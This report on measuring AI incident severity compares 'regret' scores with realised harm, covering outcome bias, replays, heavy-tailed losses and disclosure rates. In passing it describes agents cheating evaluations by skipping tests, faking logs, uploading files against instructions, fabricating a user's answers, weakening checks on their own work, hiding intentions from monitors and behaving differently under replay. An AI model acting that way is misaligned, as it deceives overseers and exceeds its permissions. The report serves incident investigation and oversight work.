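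In one of the discarded incidents, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework discards this incident at the first criterion because AI didn't cause the shooting. Regret could still apply to the alleged decision not to alert the authorities, since the people running a system also make decisions. The score would depend on how strong the warning was and how many similar warnings were false alarms.

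Gomez and colleagues considered 27 features of incidents when choosing their criteria, from the type of harm to how long the disruption lasted. None of the features covered what the AI system or its developer could have done instead. That is reasonable for an emergency procedure, where the urgent question is whom to call. They excluded the intentions behind an incident partly because assessors can rarely determine them so early. The same objection applies to regret, so it has to be scored later, from better records.

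Gomez and colleagues note that a developer often sees the dangerous event, such as the theft of a model's weights, but not the harm that follows elsewhere. Totalling the harm then requires information from victims whom the developer may never identify. Regret depends on what people and agents knew when they decided, and most of the evidence of this is on the developer's own computers.

### The records a regret estimate needs

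Public incident databases rarely contain enough information to reconstruct a decision. Ezell and colleagues point out that they depend on voluntary, mostly public information, which usually leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting). Their framework for investigating agent incidents calls for three kinds of records.

The first is the agent's activity log, including its instructions, chain of thought and actions. The log shows what information the agent had at each decision point, and sometimes which alternatives it considered. In one of Ezell and colleagues' examples, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. An investigator can tell from this that the agent knew it had another option.

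The second kind is documentation of the system and access to it, including the developer's standing instructions to the model and the "scaffolding", the software that passes information between the model and its tools. A software agent might fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding didn't show it all the error messages. The agent's regret would then be low, though the regret of the people who built the scaffolding might be high.

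The third kind is information about the tools, such as which ones the agent had, what it could do with them and whether they were working. This is the best evidence of which actions were available. For example, a log might show that an agent gave a customer generic advice, but only the tool's records would show that the order history was temporarily unavailable.

Ezell and colleagues use these records to look for three types of cause: features of the system, such as its training data; features of the context, such as a malicious web page; and errors in the agent's observation, understanding or decisions. A single incident often has all three. If a web page tricks an agent into sending private data to a stranger, the causes may include weak filtering by the developer, unlimited web access granted by the deployer, and the agent's mistake. Each cause suggests a decision point and usually a different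 person to ask about it.

Even complete logs need checking. The agents in the Hugging Face breach faked parts of theirs, so an investigator who trusted those logs would have scored decisions the agents never made. A chain of thought can also mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide its intentions. Investigators therefore need records the agent can't edit, such as network logs or records kept by the organisation at the other end of the connection.

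The investigation of the breach also left out some of the decisions that matter most for regret. OpenAI limited the investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July 2026, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. Their report can therefore support an estimate of the agents' regret but not of OpenAI's.

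### Estimating regret from a log

To apply the regret formula to an incident report, an analyst marks the decision points, lists the actions available at each, estimates each action's expected loss, subtracts the lowest expected loss from that of the action taken, and states the uncertainty.

In one of the six cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, a group of agents was told to use only local files for a task, but some of them uploaded a workbook to public file-hosting services so that the others could retrieve it. The sums of money and probabilities used to score this example are invented.

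The scorer marks the decision points, the moments when a different choice could have noticeably changed the expected loss. The upload is one, but searching for a hosting service is not, because the agents could still have stopped without doing any damage. Someone's decision to give the agents internet access for a task that needed only local files is also a decision point, though it may not appear in the agents' log.

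Marking too many decision points doesn't raise the score, because an innocent step adds zero. An agent doesn't score higher merely because its log splits one action into six commands. The scorer should treat the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as one decision-maker, and do the same for the two agents that had the same list of passwords.

The **available actions** are those the agents knew of, had permission to take and could carry out. For example, if the tool records show that the agents shared a local folder, they could have put the workbook there or stopped to ask the user. A reviewer should list these actions before reading about the damage, because some options occur to people only after they know what went wrong.

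**The scorer estimates the expected losses.** Suppose there was a 3% chance that a stranger would copy the workbook from the public site, costing its owner $100,000. The expected loss is $3,000, and the scorer adds $1,000 for disobeying a clear instruction, for a total of $4,000. The shared folder also carries some risk because the agents were connected to the internet. If that risk is a tenth as high, the expected loss is $300. Asking the user would have delayed the work overnight, at a cost of $2,500.

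**Subtract.** The shared folder was the best available action, so the regret of the upload is 4,000 − 300 = $3,700.

**State the uncertainty.** Nobody knows that the chance of copying was exactly 3%. Suppose the reviewers think it was between 1% and 10%, and that the workbook was worth between $50,000 and $200,000 to its owner. If p is the chance of copying from the public site and V is the cost, then:

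regret = (pV + 1,000) − 0.1pV = 0.9pV + 1,000

The lowest values give a regret of $1,450 and the highest give $19,000, about thirteen times as much. Even with a range this wide, the scorer can say with some confidence that this incident was worse than one with a regret of $500, but not whether it was worse than one with a regret of $10,000.

The scorer has to calculate this range from the difference between the two actions' expected losses, as in the formula. Estimated separately, the expected loss is between $1,500 and $21,000 for the upload and between $50 and $2,000 for the shared folder. Subtracting the folder's highest figure from the upload's lowest gives −$500, which is impossible if the folder was the better choice. That subtraction wrongly treats the same workbook as nearly worthless when uploaded and very valuable in the shared folder. If both losses depend on the same unknown quantity,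 much of the uncertainty cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

### Two errors in choosing the best alternative

If the scorer overlooks the best option, the regret comes out too low. In the workbook case, a scorer who didn't know about the shared folder would compare the upload with asking the user. The regret would be 4,000 − 2,500 = $1,500, less than half the correct figure. This favours developers who document their systems poorly, because an investigator can't count undocumented safeguards.

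A scorer can also overestimate regret, though this error is less obvious. Suppose an agent's action and every alternative to it have an expected loss of 20, so the agent's true regret is zero. The scorer knows the expected loss of the action taken, but independently estimates each alternative's as 10 or 30 with equal probability. With two alternatives, there is a 75% chance that at least one is estimated at 10, so estimated regret averages 7.5. With four, it averages about 9.4. Estimated regret rises as the scorer considers more alternatives, even though the agent had no better option.

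This happens because the scorer picks the alternative with the lowest estimated loss, and that estimate is often low only because of error. One remedy is to have one group of reviewers choose the best alternative and a second group independently estimate its loss. The second group's estimate averages 20, so the estimated regret averages zero. Some individual estimates of regret will be negative, even though true regret can't be, but the scorer has to keep them when averaging over many incidents because rounding them up to zero would bring the bias back.

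### Expert panels and outcome bias

Expert panels are the most familiar way to make these estimates, and there may be no good substitute for incidents with unusual facts. Panels can question the people involved, notice that a supposedly available option would never have worked, and explain their reasoning to a court. Their main weakness is that they usually know the outcome of the incident when they judge it.

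Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested how knowing the outcome of a decision affects people's judgement of it. In five studies, they gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions or gambles and their results. In one case, a man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would probably lengthen his life but that kills 8% of patients. His doctor goes ahead, and the man either recovers or dies. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so the result was not evidence of whether the choice had been sensible.

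The students still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when it turned out well. They also rated the decision-maker as more competent and were more willing to let that person decide for them. In the gambles, they thought better of a choice if the rejected option would have paid badly. Students who were asked said that results shouldn't affect their ratings, but the results affected them anyway.

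This is a serious problem for a regret score, because scores from a panel with the same bias would partly measure realised harm. The participants were students with no professional experience of reviewing decisions, and trained investigators may do better. But telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough, because the students showed the bias even though they already agreed with that principle.

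A better solution is to hide the outcome, which is fairly easy with an activity log. The investigator can cut the log off just before the decision and ask the panel to estimate the losses from there. The panel will still suspect that something went wrong, because it was asked for a review. Mixing in logs from similar tasks that ended well would help, if the reviewers can't tell which are which. Hiding the outcome won't work for a breach as famous as the one at Hugging Face.

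Expert reviewers also disagree with each other. *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001) examined whether better care would have saved patients who died, which is very close to the question behind regret scoring. Fourteen trained physicians carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They rated almost 23% of the deaths among patients receiving active care as at least possibly preventable, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable.

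The reliability of these ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers, where 1 would be perfect. This is close to the 0.31 that two experts reached when rating the severity of AI harms for MIT, although the two statistics aren't directly comparable. Reviewers of AI agents have had only a few years to agree on good practice, while physicians can work from a patient's body, a medical chart and a long tradition of agreed treatments. There is little reason to expect the AI reviewers to be more reliable at first.

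The physicians also estimated that 6% of the patients would have left hospital alive with the best possible care. After adjusting for variability and skew in the ratings, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5% would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health, or roughly one patient in every 10,000 admissions. Some of the drop comes from the stricter question, since many of the patients were already very ill. The rest comes from adjusting for disagreement among reviewers, since a few high ratings can raise an average a great deal.

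A panel scoring AI incidents has to agree on what counts as a better outcome before it estimates how likely that outcome was, and a scorer should never rely on a single reviewer. Hayward and Hofer's physicians had an easier task in one respect, because they only had to judge whether a patient would have lived. A regret estimate requires the chance of an outcome as it stood before the decision, and reviewers who know about the death may struggle to estimate it.

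### Language models as judges

A language model can read a long log much faster than a panel can, and it can review every run instead of a handful. OpenAI already uses models for a related task. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect when an AI system has done something wrong and diagnose the problem, based on how users respond.

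Using users' responses to find incidents is sensible, but those responses contain information about the outcome. If an agent takes a terrible risk and no harm results, the user may well thank it. A model that estimates regret should therefore be given the log only up to the decision, like a human panel, and a different model should look for the incidents.

An investigator can test a language model directly for outcome bias, which is a large advantage over human reviewers. The investigator gives the model the same log in two separate sessions, once with a harmless ending and once with a disastrous one, so that the first answer can't affect the second. Any consistent difference between the two regret estimates is bias. Human reviewers would remember the first version, so testing them this way requires two separate groups.

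Passing this test wouldn't make the estimates correct. A model could ignore the ending completely and still treat public file-hosting services as safe, or favour agents that behave as it does. It would help to use judges from several developers and to compare their estimates with those of a blinded panel on a sample of cases. If the judges agree with each other but not with the panel, their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

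### Replaying the agent from a logged state

A third method is to restore the agent and its surroundings to the moment before the decision, make it take a different action, and see what happens. Repeating this many times gives an average loss for each alternative. Nobody can do this with a hospital patient, and being able to rerun a decision is probably the best reason to hope that regret will be easier to estimate for AI agents than for people.

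To replay an incident, an investigator needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and scaffolding, and tools that respond as they did at the time. This requires largely the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping, plus a copy of any files or databases that the agent could change. Replays are easiest for incidents that began in a test, such as OpenAI's, because the developer built the environment and may still have it. They are hardest when the agent dealt with outsiders, because an investigator cannot reproduce, for example, what Hugging Face's security staff did on a particular weekend in July.

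Replays also measure something slightly different from the formula, because the agent keeps making its usual mistakes after the substituted action. The resulting average loss is right for scoring the manager who deployed the agent. To score the agent itself, the investigator has to replace those later mistakes with the best choices.

Rare disasters are also hard to assess by replay. If 1,000 replays produce no disaster, the investigator can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 0.3%. For a disaster that would cost $10 million, the expected loss could still be as high as $30,000, which is more than the whole regret of the workbook case. Showing that the probability is below one in a million would take about three million replays without a disaster. For such risks, the investigator has to replay the few steps that lead up to the disaster and estimate the probability of each,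 or go back to asking experts.

The agent may also recognise that it is in a replay and behave better than it did the first time, particularly if the copied environment contains dates or addresses that no longer make sense. A simple check is to run replays that leave the agent free to choose and count how often it repeats the original action. If it uploaded the workbook in the real run but does so in only 2 of 100 replays, either the upload was unlikely to begin with or the copy differs from the original in some way that matters.

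The three methods suit different parts of the estimate. Replays can show how often an agent recovers from a mistake, but the owner or a panel has to judge what a leaked workbook is worth. A language model can search thousands of logs for decisions worth replaying. Neither replays nor a language model can help much with a decision that the logs don't record, such as OpenAI's choice to continue its tests after the first warnings. To assess that choice, someone has to find out who saw the warnings and when, and ask them what else they considered doing.

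## Luck, near misses and rare severe incidents

Suppose a company's AI agents cause 1,000 small incidents a year, costing $1,000 each, and also have a one in twenty chance each year of causing a $100 million disaster. The small incidents add up to $1 million a year. The disaster adds an average of $5 million a year, which is five sixths of the expected harm, but in nineteen years out of twenty it isn't in the total of realised harm.

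Scoring this company on one year's reports gives either $1 million or at least $101 million, while the true average is $6 million. Even ten years of reports have a 60% chance of containing no disaster.

The total can also fall when expected harm rises. If the company halves its small incidents while the yearly chance of a disaster doubles to one in ten, expected harm rises from $6 million to $10.5 million a year. But in nine years out of ten, the reported total will be only $500,000, and the company will look twice as safe as it did in earlier years without a disaster.

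### Apollo Research's coding sessions

*Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) argues that severe incidents involving AI models could continue or get worse even as common failures become rarer. Recent system cards, which describe how developers tested a model, report that models misbehave less often. But tests and training mostly target common failures that do little harm.

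The evidence comes from 25,400 coding-agent sessions at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The most costly 10% of sessions made up 57% of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes, and the most costly 1% made up 20%.

Measuring the harm a mistake caused is closer to totalling realised harm than to measuring regret. An assessor has to compare the session with one in which the agent didn't make the mistake, but doesn't need to list the agent's options or estimate the probability of damage that never happened. Unless the assessor also counts damage that might have followed, an agent that took a terrible risk but caused no harm scores zero. Like regret, this measure excludes losses nobody could have prevented, because no mistake caused them.

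A Pareto distribution and a cutoff Pareto distribution fitted Apollo's data best. The Pareto is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but much less rare than most people would guess. The cutoff Pareto's tail eventually falls much faster. An exponential distribution, whose tail is thinner still, fitted much worse.

The two best curves give very different predictions for larger numbers of sessions. With 254 million sessions, 10,000 times the existing number, the costliest would typically cost about $10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and about $760,000 under the Pareto. Both curves describe the existing sessions well, so the difference comes almost entirely from extrapolating beyond them.

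### The Pareto calculation

Under a Pareto distribution, the probability that a cost exceeds x is:

P(cost > x) = (m / x)ᵃ

Here m is the smallest possible cost and a is the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If a is 1.5, one session in 1,000 costs more than 100 times the minimum, and one in a million costs more than 10,000 times the minimum.

The formula also gives the share of the total that comes from the costliest sessions. The costliest fraction p of sessions begins at a cost of m × p^(−1/a). The average cost above any threshold is a/(a − 1) times that threshold, so the costliest group averages p^(−1/a) times as much as sessions in general. Multiplying this by the size of the group gives:

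top share = p^(1 − 1/a)

This works only if a is greater than 1, because otherwise the average cost is infinite.

Apollo's two shares give different values for the exponent a. It has to be about 1.32 for the costliest 10% to make up 57% of the total, but about 1.54 for the costliest 1% to make up 20%.

| | Share of the costliest 10% | Share of the costliest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's sessions | 57% | 20% |
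| Pareto with a ≈ 1.32 | 57% | 32% |
| Pareto with a ≈ 1.54 | 45% | 20% |
| Exponential | 33% | 6% |

In Apollo's data, the top 10% of sessions account for 57% of the cost, and the top 1% account for 20%. No single Pareto curve over the whole range can match both figures. A Pareto curve has the same shape at every scale, so if the top 10% account for 57% of the cost, the top 1% should account for 57% of that 57%, or about 32% of the total.

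This suggests that the costs thin out towards the top, as they would under a cutoff Pareto. But it doesn't rule out a heavy tail, because a Pareto curve may describe only the large costs. If the curve begins with the costliest 10%, the two shares are consistent with an exponent of about 1.83. That is a thinner tail than either of the other exponents gives, but 10,000 times as many sessions would still make the typical largest cost about 150 times as large. Under an exponential, it would only about double.

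### What one year's total is worth

All three exponents are below 2, and a Pareto distribution with an exponent below 2 has infinite variance, so averages settle very slowly. Cutting the typical error of an average to a tenth takes 100 times as many observations with most kinds of data, but about 1,000 times as many when the exponent is 1.5.

Most years will also be below the long-run average, with an occasional year far above it. A change from one year to the next may therefore show only that a large incident happened in December instead of January. A scorer can smooth the series by capping the largest incidents or leaving them out, but that discards most of the harm. It is better to publish the total with and without the largest incident, so that readers can see how much that incident adds.

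Banks separate the losses they expect from the much larger ones they have to survive, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents. Expected harm is the average, which an organisation can budget for. Unexpected harm is the gap between that average and a very bad result, such as one that only 0.1% of cases exceed. In the paper's worked example, that result is 210 times the expected loss. Banks cover such losses with capital, but the paper argues that with AI agents the protection has to come from containment, and that irreversible harm can only be prevented.

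In this example, attackers trigger only 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst 1%. If nobody happened to attack the agents for a year, we would therefore learn very little from that year's incidents about how much harm the agents could do.

Waiting for more years of data might not help either, because the agents keep changing. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. Statistical models based on past losses will always lag behind. The worst incidents also appear to be getting worse, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025, so an average that includes 2022 may describe a kind of risk that hardly exists any more.

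Incidents may also happen at the same time. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could hit thousands of deployers in the same week. Insurers normally rely on some customers' good years to offset others' bad ones, and a shared fault removes much of that protection. A scorer with a thousand reports of the same fault has closer to one independent observation than a thousand.

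### Near misses

Regret deals with the part of this problem that comes from luck. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) contains a simple model that shows how large that part can be. Several firms rely on the same software service, and misaligned AI agents cause incidents at random. Each incident has a probability s of disrupting the service for everyone. If the expected number of incidents is N, the probability of at least one widespread loss is:

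1 − e^(−sN)

Suppose that many identical companies each have an average of 50 incidents a year, and that one incident in 100 disrupts the service and causes a widespread loss. Each company then expects 0.5 such losses a year (sN = 0.5), and about 39% of the companies will have at least one in any given year. Their agents behave no worse than those of the other 61%. A total of realised harm separates the two groups sharply, while regret gives them similar scores, apart from chance differences in how many incidents each company had.

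So regret can be as high for a near miss as for a disaster, as in the two endings of the database example. The same is true of the self-driving car that misses a red light, if it had equally little information in both cases about who was on the crossing.

How close an incident came to disaster is therefore a poor guide to its regret score. If a car stops a hand's width from a child who ran out from behind a van, its regret score may be zero, because it was driving slowly and braked at once. A car that runs a red light at 60 miles an hour scores far higher, even if it meets nobody.

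A near miss shouldn't get the score of the worst possible outcome. If an agent deletes a database knowing that a tested backup exists, a total loss is possible but very unlikely, so that risk adds little to the regret.

A scorer who can't work out what else the agent could have done might use the highest expected loss reached during the incident. In the database example, this was 50, just after the agent decided to continue. The final toss-up doesn't affect this score, but earlier luck does. An agent that skipped the backup and never got a warning would score only 5, even if it would have ignored a warning.

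Some researchers already count bad conduct as severe even when it did little damage. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to review 8,600 real coding sessions for cases where the agent overstated its success or weakened the checks on its own work. A case counted as severe if it had serious consequences or the conduct was flagrant. Of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, 1.8% contained severe overstatement and 1.9% contained severe weakening of checks.

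In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a project, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up all 16 answers and saved them as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user noticed and objected, and the file was withdrawn. The damage was slight, so the case counted as severe only because of what the agent did.

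Like regret, this rule ignores a lucky escape, but the judge considers only consequences that are evident from the transcript and doesn't treat an honest mistake as flagrant. If a scorer applied the same rule to all AI incidents, an agent that carelessly ran a dangerous command it sincerely believed was safe would not get a severe rating as long as nothing broke, even though its regret score could be very large.

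The rule is much easier to apply, however, because nobody has to estimate a probability. It also covers deliberate deception, which a regret score reflects only if the scorer counts lost trust as a harm.

### Differences in stakes

Even with luck removed, a few decisions can account for much of the total regret. If an agent always skips a free safety check before editing a project, and each edit therefore has a 1% chance of destroying the project, the regret is 1% of the project's value. If project values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, so do the regrets. The top 10% of decisions then account for 46% of the regret, and the top 1% account for 22%. Realised losses are just as concentrated among the projects the agent destroys.

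Regret makes better use of the data. The agent destroys only one project in 100, so a harm total reflects one decision in 100, while a regret total includes all of them. With this exponent, 100 times as many observations reduce the typical error of the average by a factor of about 4.6. But a scorer who sees only a few hundred decisions could still miss the handful that matter most.

The concentration would be lower if the agent took more care with valuable projects. But it could be higher, because an agent might be most error-prone on large, complicated systems, where a mistake also does the most harm. Banks use the term "wrong-way risk" for a similar pattern, in which the amount a borrower owes tends to rise just as the borrower becomes less likely to pay.

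When mistakes are more likely on decisions where they cause larger losses, multiplying the average chance of a mistake by the average loss from one gives too low a figure. In the worked example in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, the true expected loss is 2.1 times that figure. The error is far larger for the worst cases. To avoid it, the scorer has to estimate the probability and the loss for each decision, or at least for groups of similar decisions.

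### Disasters that have not happened

Removing luck from a severity score makes it depend on estimated probabilities. These are hard to estimate for the disasters that matter most, because many of them have never occurred.

Suppose a developer continues a dangerous test that it could have stopped for free, and the worst outcome would cost $10 billion. That outcome adds $1,000 to the regret if its chance was one in 10 million, or $100,000 if its chance was one in 100,000. The wiped server at the accounting firm had a regret of $35,000, so the probability estimate determines whether the test ranks well below or well above it. Two sensible experts could easily disagree by that much, and the developer's lawyers could find one who supports the lower figure.

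Some institutions estimate such costs anyway. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends doing the same for the most severe AI risks. Having to set a price is useful because it makes people state their assumptions, but those assumptions may still be wrong. An insurer can charge extra for being unsure, whereas a scorer who adds a margin for uncertainty penalises the developer for the scorer's own ignorance.

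An estimate of this kind needs both the probability of the event and the distribution of losses if it happens. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses the example of an AI system that helps someone make and use a biological weapon. Researchers can predict some environmental disasters from established geophysical and ecological models, but they first have to imagine what an AI-assisted attack would look like.

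The paper gives the exponential as one of the simplest loss distributions, and stresses that even this requires the analyst to be able to specify the losses. The choice of distribution can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Under an exponential, the probability of a loss more than 20 times the average is about one in 485 million. Under a Pareto with the same average and an exponent of 1.5, it is about one in 465. Apollo's sessions are a reason not to use the exponential just because it is simple, although they involved ordinary coding mistakes, which may tell us little about biological weapons.

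Developers can estimate some rare behaviour more directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the probability that each test query produces an unwanted behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so a developer can extrapolate beyond the queries it has tested. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries.

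For regret, this method is a much better source of probabilities than a panel's guess. But it predicts how often a model will misbehave, not how much harm will result. A model that explains a dangerous synthesis to a curious student does no damage, and the forecast doesn't estimate how many of the people asking would use the answer to cause harm.

### Why outcomes should still count

Counting outcomes helps correct bad estimates. Suppose reviewers think that a type of decision leads to a serious loss once in 1,000 times. If 1,000 such decisions produce five serious losses, the reviewers are almost certainly wrong, because at their estimated rate five or more would occur less than 0.4% of the time. A scorer who measured regret without comparing it with the harm that followed would keep using the wrong estimate.

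Even a single disaster can be strong evidence. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of a breach at one in 10,000 a year. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the safety case is right, and a 10% chance that it is badly wrong and the true figure is one in 100. If a breach happens in the first year, the probability that the safety case was wrong rises from 10% to about 92%:

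(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.92

A quiet year, by contrast, would have changed the reviewer's view very little, which makes it hard to check estimates of rare disasters before one happens.

This kind of learning differs from outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, so the result gave them no reason to change their minds. Investigators of AI incidents seldom know that much. A disaster may be their first sign that a safeguard was weak, or that a warning they had dismissed was serious.

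If the developer could have found the weakness with an ordinary test, the breach is a good reason to raise the estimate of its regret. If nobody could reasonably have known about the weakness, the regret for the original decision stays low. The same decision a month later would have a much higher regret, because by then the developer would know about the breach.

One can also argue that a severity score should count luck for its own sake. People generally blame a driver who kills someone more than an equally careless driver who gets home safely, and philosophers call the puzzle of whether they should "moral luck". A severity score can count luck without solving that puzzle, because severity can describe the event as well as the person or system responsible, and an event that kills someone is worse than one that only frightens them.

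Victims deserve a record of what happened to them, whoever was at fault. Under regret alone, a death that follows the best available decision scores zero, and so do a thousand such deaths. Families would need a record to claim compensation, and the public would need one to judge whether a use of AI is worth its unavoidable losses. A regret score can address that second question if the scorer also assesses the decision to deploy the system, but without a count of the deaths, people may not think to assess it.

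Publishing realised harm beside regret preserves this record. Adding the two into one score would count recklessness twice when a reckless decision ended badly, because realised harm already includes the regret.

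## How each measure ranks developers

Ranking developers by realised harm may give the opposite order to ranking them by regret. Suppose three developers each sell an AI agent. Developer A's agent is a general office assistant with 10 million sessions a year. B's agent sorts and forwards routine e-mail, and C's recovers files from failing disks, each with 1 million sessions a year.

Some disks would fail during C's sessions even if its agent always made the best choice, so C's unavoidable loss averages $0.30 a session. Its regret is only $0.01. B's work is safer, with an unavoidable loss of $0.01, but its agent is careless and adds $0.25 of regret. A has an unavoidable loss of $0.08 and regret of $0.02. If luck averages out over the year, the harm per session is the unavoidable loss plus the regret, but a single rare disaster could keep luck from averaging out.

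| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Unavoidable loss per session | $0.08 | $0.01 | $0.30 |
| Regret per session | $0.02 | $0.25 | $0.01 |
| Harm per session | $0.10 | $0.26 | $0.31 |
| Total harm | $1,000,000 | $260,000 | $310,000 |
| Total regret | $200,000 | $250,000 | $10,000 |

From worst to best, the orders are:

- Total harm: A, C, B
- Harm per session: C, B, A
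- Total regret: B, A, C
- Regret per session: B, A, C

Each developer is worst by one measure and best by another, so all three could truthfully advertise themselves as the safest.

Dividing total harm by sessions moves A from worst to best, because A has ten times as many sessions as C but causes less than a third as much harm in each. Switching from harm per session to regret per session moves C from worst to best, because 97% of the harm in C's sessions was unavoidable. B becomes the worst because better decisions would have prevented 96% of its harm. B ranked best on total harm only because it had few sessions and easy work.

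The two regret measures give the same ranking here, but they could differ. If A grew beyond 12.5 million sessions without changing its agent, it would have more total regret than B.

The right measure depends on who is using it. A compensation fund needs to know the total harm, because it may have to pay for it. A regulator who wants to prevent as much damage as possible should look at total regret, which makes A almost as good a target for inspection as B, even though A's agent is far more careful. A customer wants to know the harm per session on their own kind of task, which none of these averages gives directly.

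### Choosing a unit of exposure

Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could occur, and sessions are only one way to count it. Suppose an average session lasts two minutes for A, half an hour for B and two hours for C. Per hour of work, A's agent causes $3.00 of harm, B's $0.52 and C's about $0.16. A moves from best to worst by realised harm, and it also becomes the worst by regret, at $0.60 an hour, compared with $0.50 for B and half a cent for C.

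A good unit for measuring the rate of harm counts the chances to do harm. Hours are a poor choice for agents, because an agent can read for an hour and then delete a database in a second. Consequential actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, are a better choice, but an agent that took many needless ones would then have a lower rate of harm. Finished tasks may be the best compromise, because the customer wants the task done and doesn't care how many steps it takes.

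Tasks also differ in size and danger, so even this unit makes sense only for comparing developers whose agents do similar work. To compare A, B and C, the scorer has to adjust for those differences.

### Adjusting for riskier work

Hospitals have the same problem, because a hospital that takes the sickest patients will usually have more deaths. Health services therefore compare hospitals by a standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of patients who died divided by the number expected to die. To calculate the expected number, statisticians estimate from many hospitals' records how the risk of death depends on age, diagnosis and other illnesses, then add up the estimated risks for one hospital's patients. A ratio of 1 means the hospital had as many deaths as an average hospital would have had with the same patients.

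Suppose that in an average hospital, low-risk patients have a 1% chance of dying and high-risk patients have a 20% chance. A local hospital treats 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, so its expected number of deaths is 9 + 20 = 29. If 35 patients die, its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.21. A specialist hospital treats 500 patients of each kind, so its expected number is 5 + 100 = 105. If 100 die, its ratio is 0.95. The specialist hospital has nearly three times as many deaths among the same number of patients, but it gives better care.

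The ratio depends on good records of how ill the patients were, which statisticians call the case mix. If the specialist hospital's staff fail to record the serious illnesses of half the high-risk patients, the calculation treats 250 of them as low-risk. The expected number of deaths falls to 7.5 + 50 = 57.5 and the ratio rises to 1.74, so the better hospital now looks much worse, although the same people died. Staff who record every minor illness cause the opposite error and make their hospital look better than it is. Some risk factors, such as how frail a patient was on arrival, may not be recorded.

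For AI agents, the equivalent ratio would be a developer's realised harm divided by the harm an average agent would have caused on the same tasks. Calculating it takes much less work than estimating regret, because nobody has to judge individual decisions. Over enough sessions, it should often give a similar ranking. The benchmark is easier to meet, though. If every agent on the market skipped backups, they could all have ratios near 1 despite high regret.

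Dividing each developer's harm by its unavoidable loss also exaggerates small risks. B scores 26, A scores 1.25 and C scores 1.03, the same order as for regret. But a fourth developer with an unavoidable loss of a tenth of a cent and a regret of one cent would score 11, although it causes no more avoidable harm per session than C. Subtracting the unavoidable loss avoids this problem.

However, subtraction is very sensitive to errors in the case mix. Suppose the scorer classifies C's disk recovery as ordinary IT support, where the average unavoidable loss is $0.05. C's apparent regret rises from $0.01 to $0.26, and C ranks as the worst of the three. Even a 10% error can change the order. If the scorer puts C's unavoidable loss at $0.27 instead of $0.30, C's apparent regret rises to $0.04, twice A's. A scorer who has the logs can do better by comparing the available actions at each decision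 point, because this cancels out much of the uncertainty about how fragile each disk was.

C's regret also depends on whether the dangerous work had to be done this way. Suppose C could have passed the most fragile disks to human specialists, cutting the average loss to $0.20 a session, including their fees. Then the company, though not its agent, could have avoided $0.11 of the loss, and C ranks between B and A on regret per session. If scorers never examine the decision to offer a service, a developer can excuse almost any amount of harm by pointing out how dangerous the work is.

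Regret should also be measured against the same alternatives for every developer, because a more capable agent has better options and can have higher regret for the same conduct.

### Developers that find and report more

So far we have assumed that the scorer knows about every incident. In practice, the developer has to notice an incident and then decide to publish it, unless somebody else publishes it first.

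Suppose developers D and E each have 1,000 incidents a year, with an average regret of $400. In each case, 50 of the incidents do damage, averaging $8,000, so both developers have $400,000 of harm and $400,000 of regret. D reviews most of its logs, finds 80% of its incidents and publishes 90% of those, or 72% of the total. E finds 20% and publishes half of those, or 10% of the total.

If the published incidents are typical, the public learns of $288,000 each of harm and regret at D, and $40,000 of each at E. D looks 7.2 times as bad as E by both measures. If D used what it learned to halve its number of incidents, it would still look 3.6 times as bad.

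Differences in disclosure can distort regret more than they distort the harm total. Victims tend to notice when their data disappears, so suppose that all 50 damaging incidents at each company become public whatever the company does. The harm totals are then equal, as they should be. But near misses often appear only in the developer's own logs. D publishes 684 of its 950 near misses and E publishes 95, so the published regret is $293,600 for D and $58,000 for E, which still makes D look five times as bad as E.

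The correction is simple if the scorer knows what share of its incidents each company finds and publishes. Dividing D's 720 published incidents by 0.72 and E's 100 by 0.10 gives 1,000 for each. Those shares are difficult to measure, particularly at a company that isn't looking very hard for incidents.

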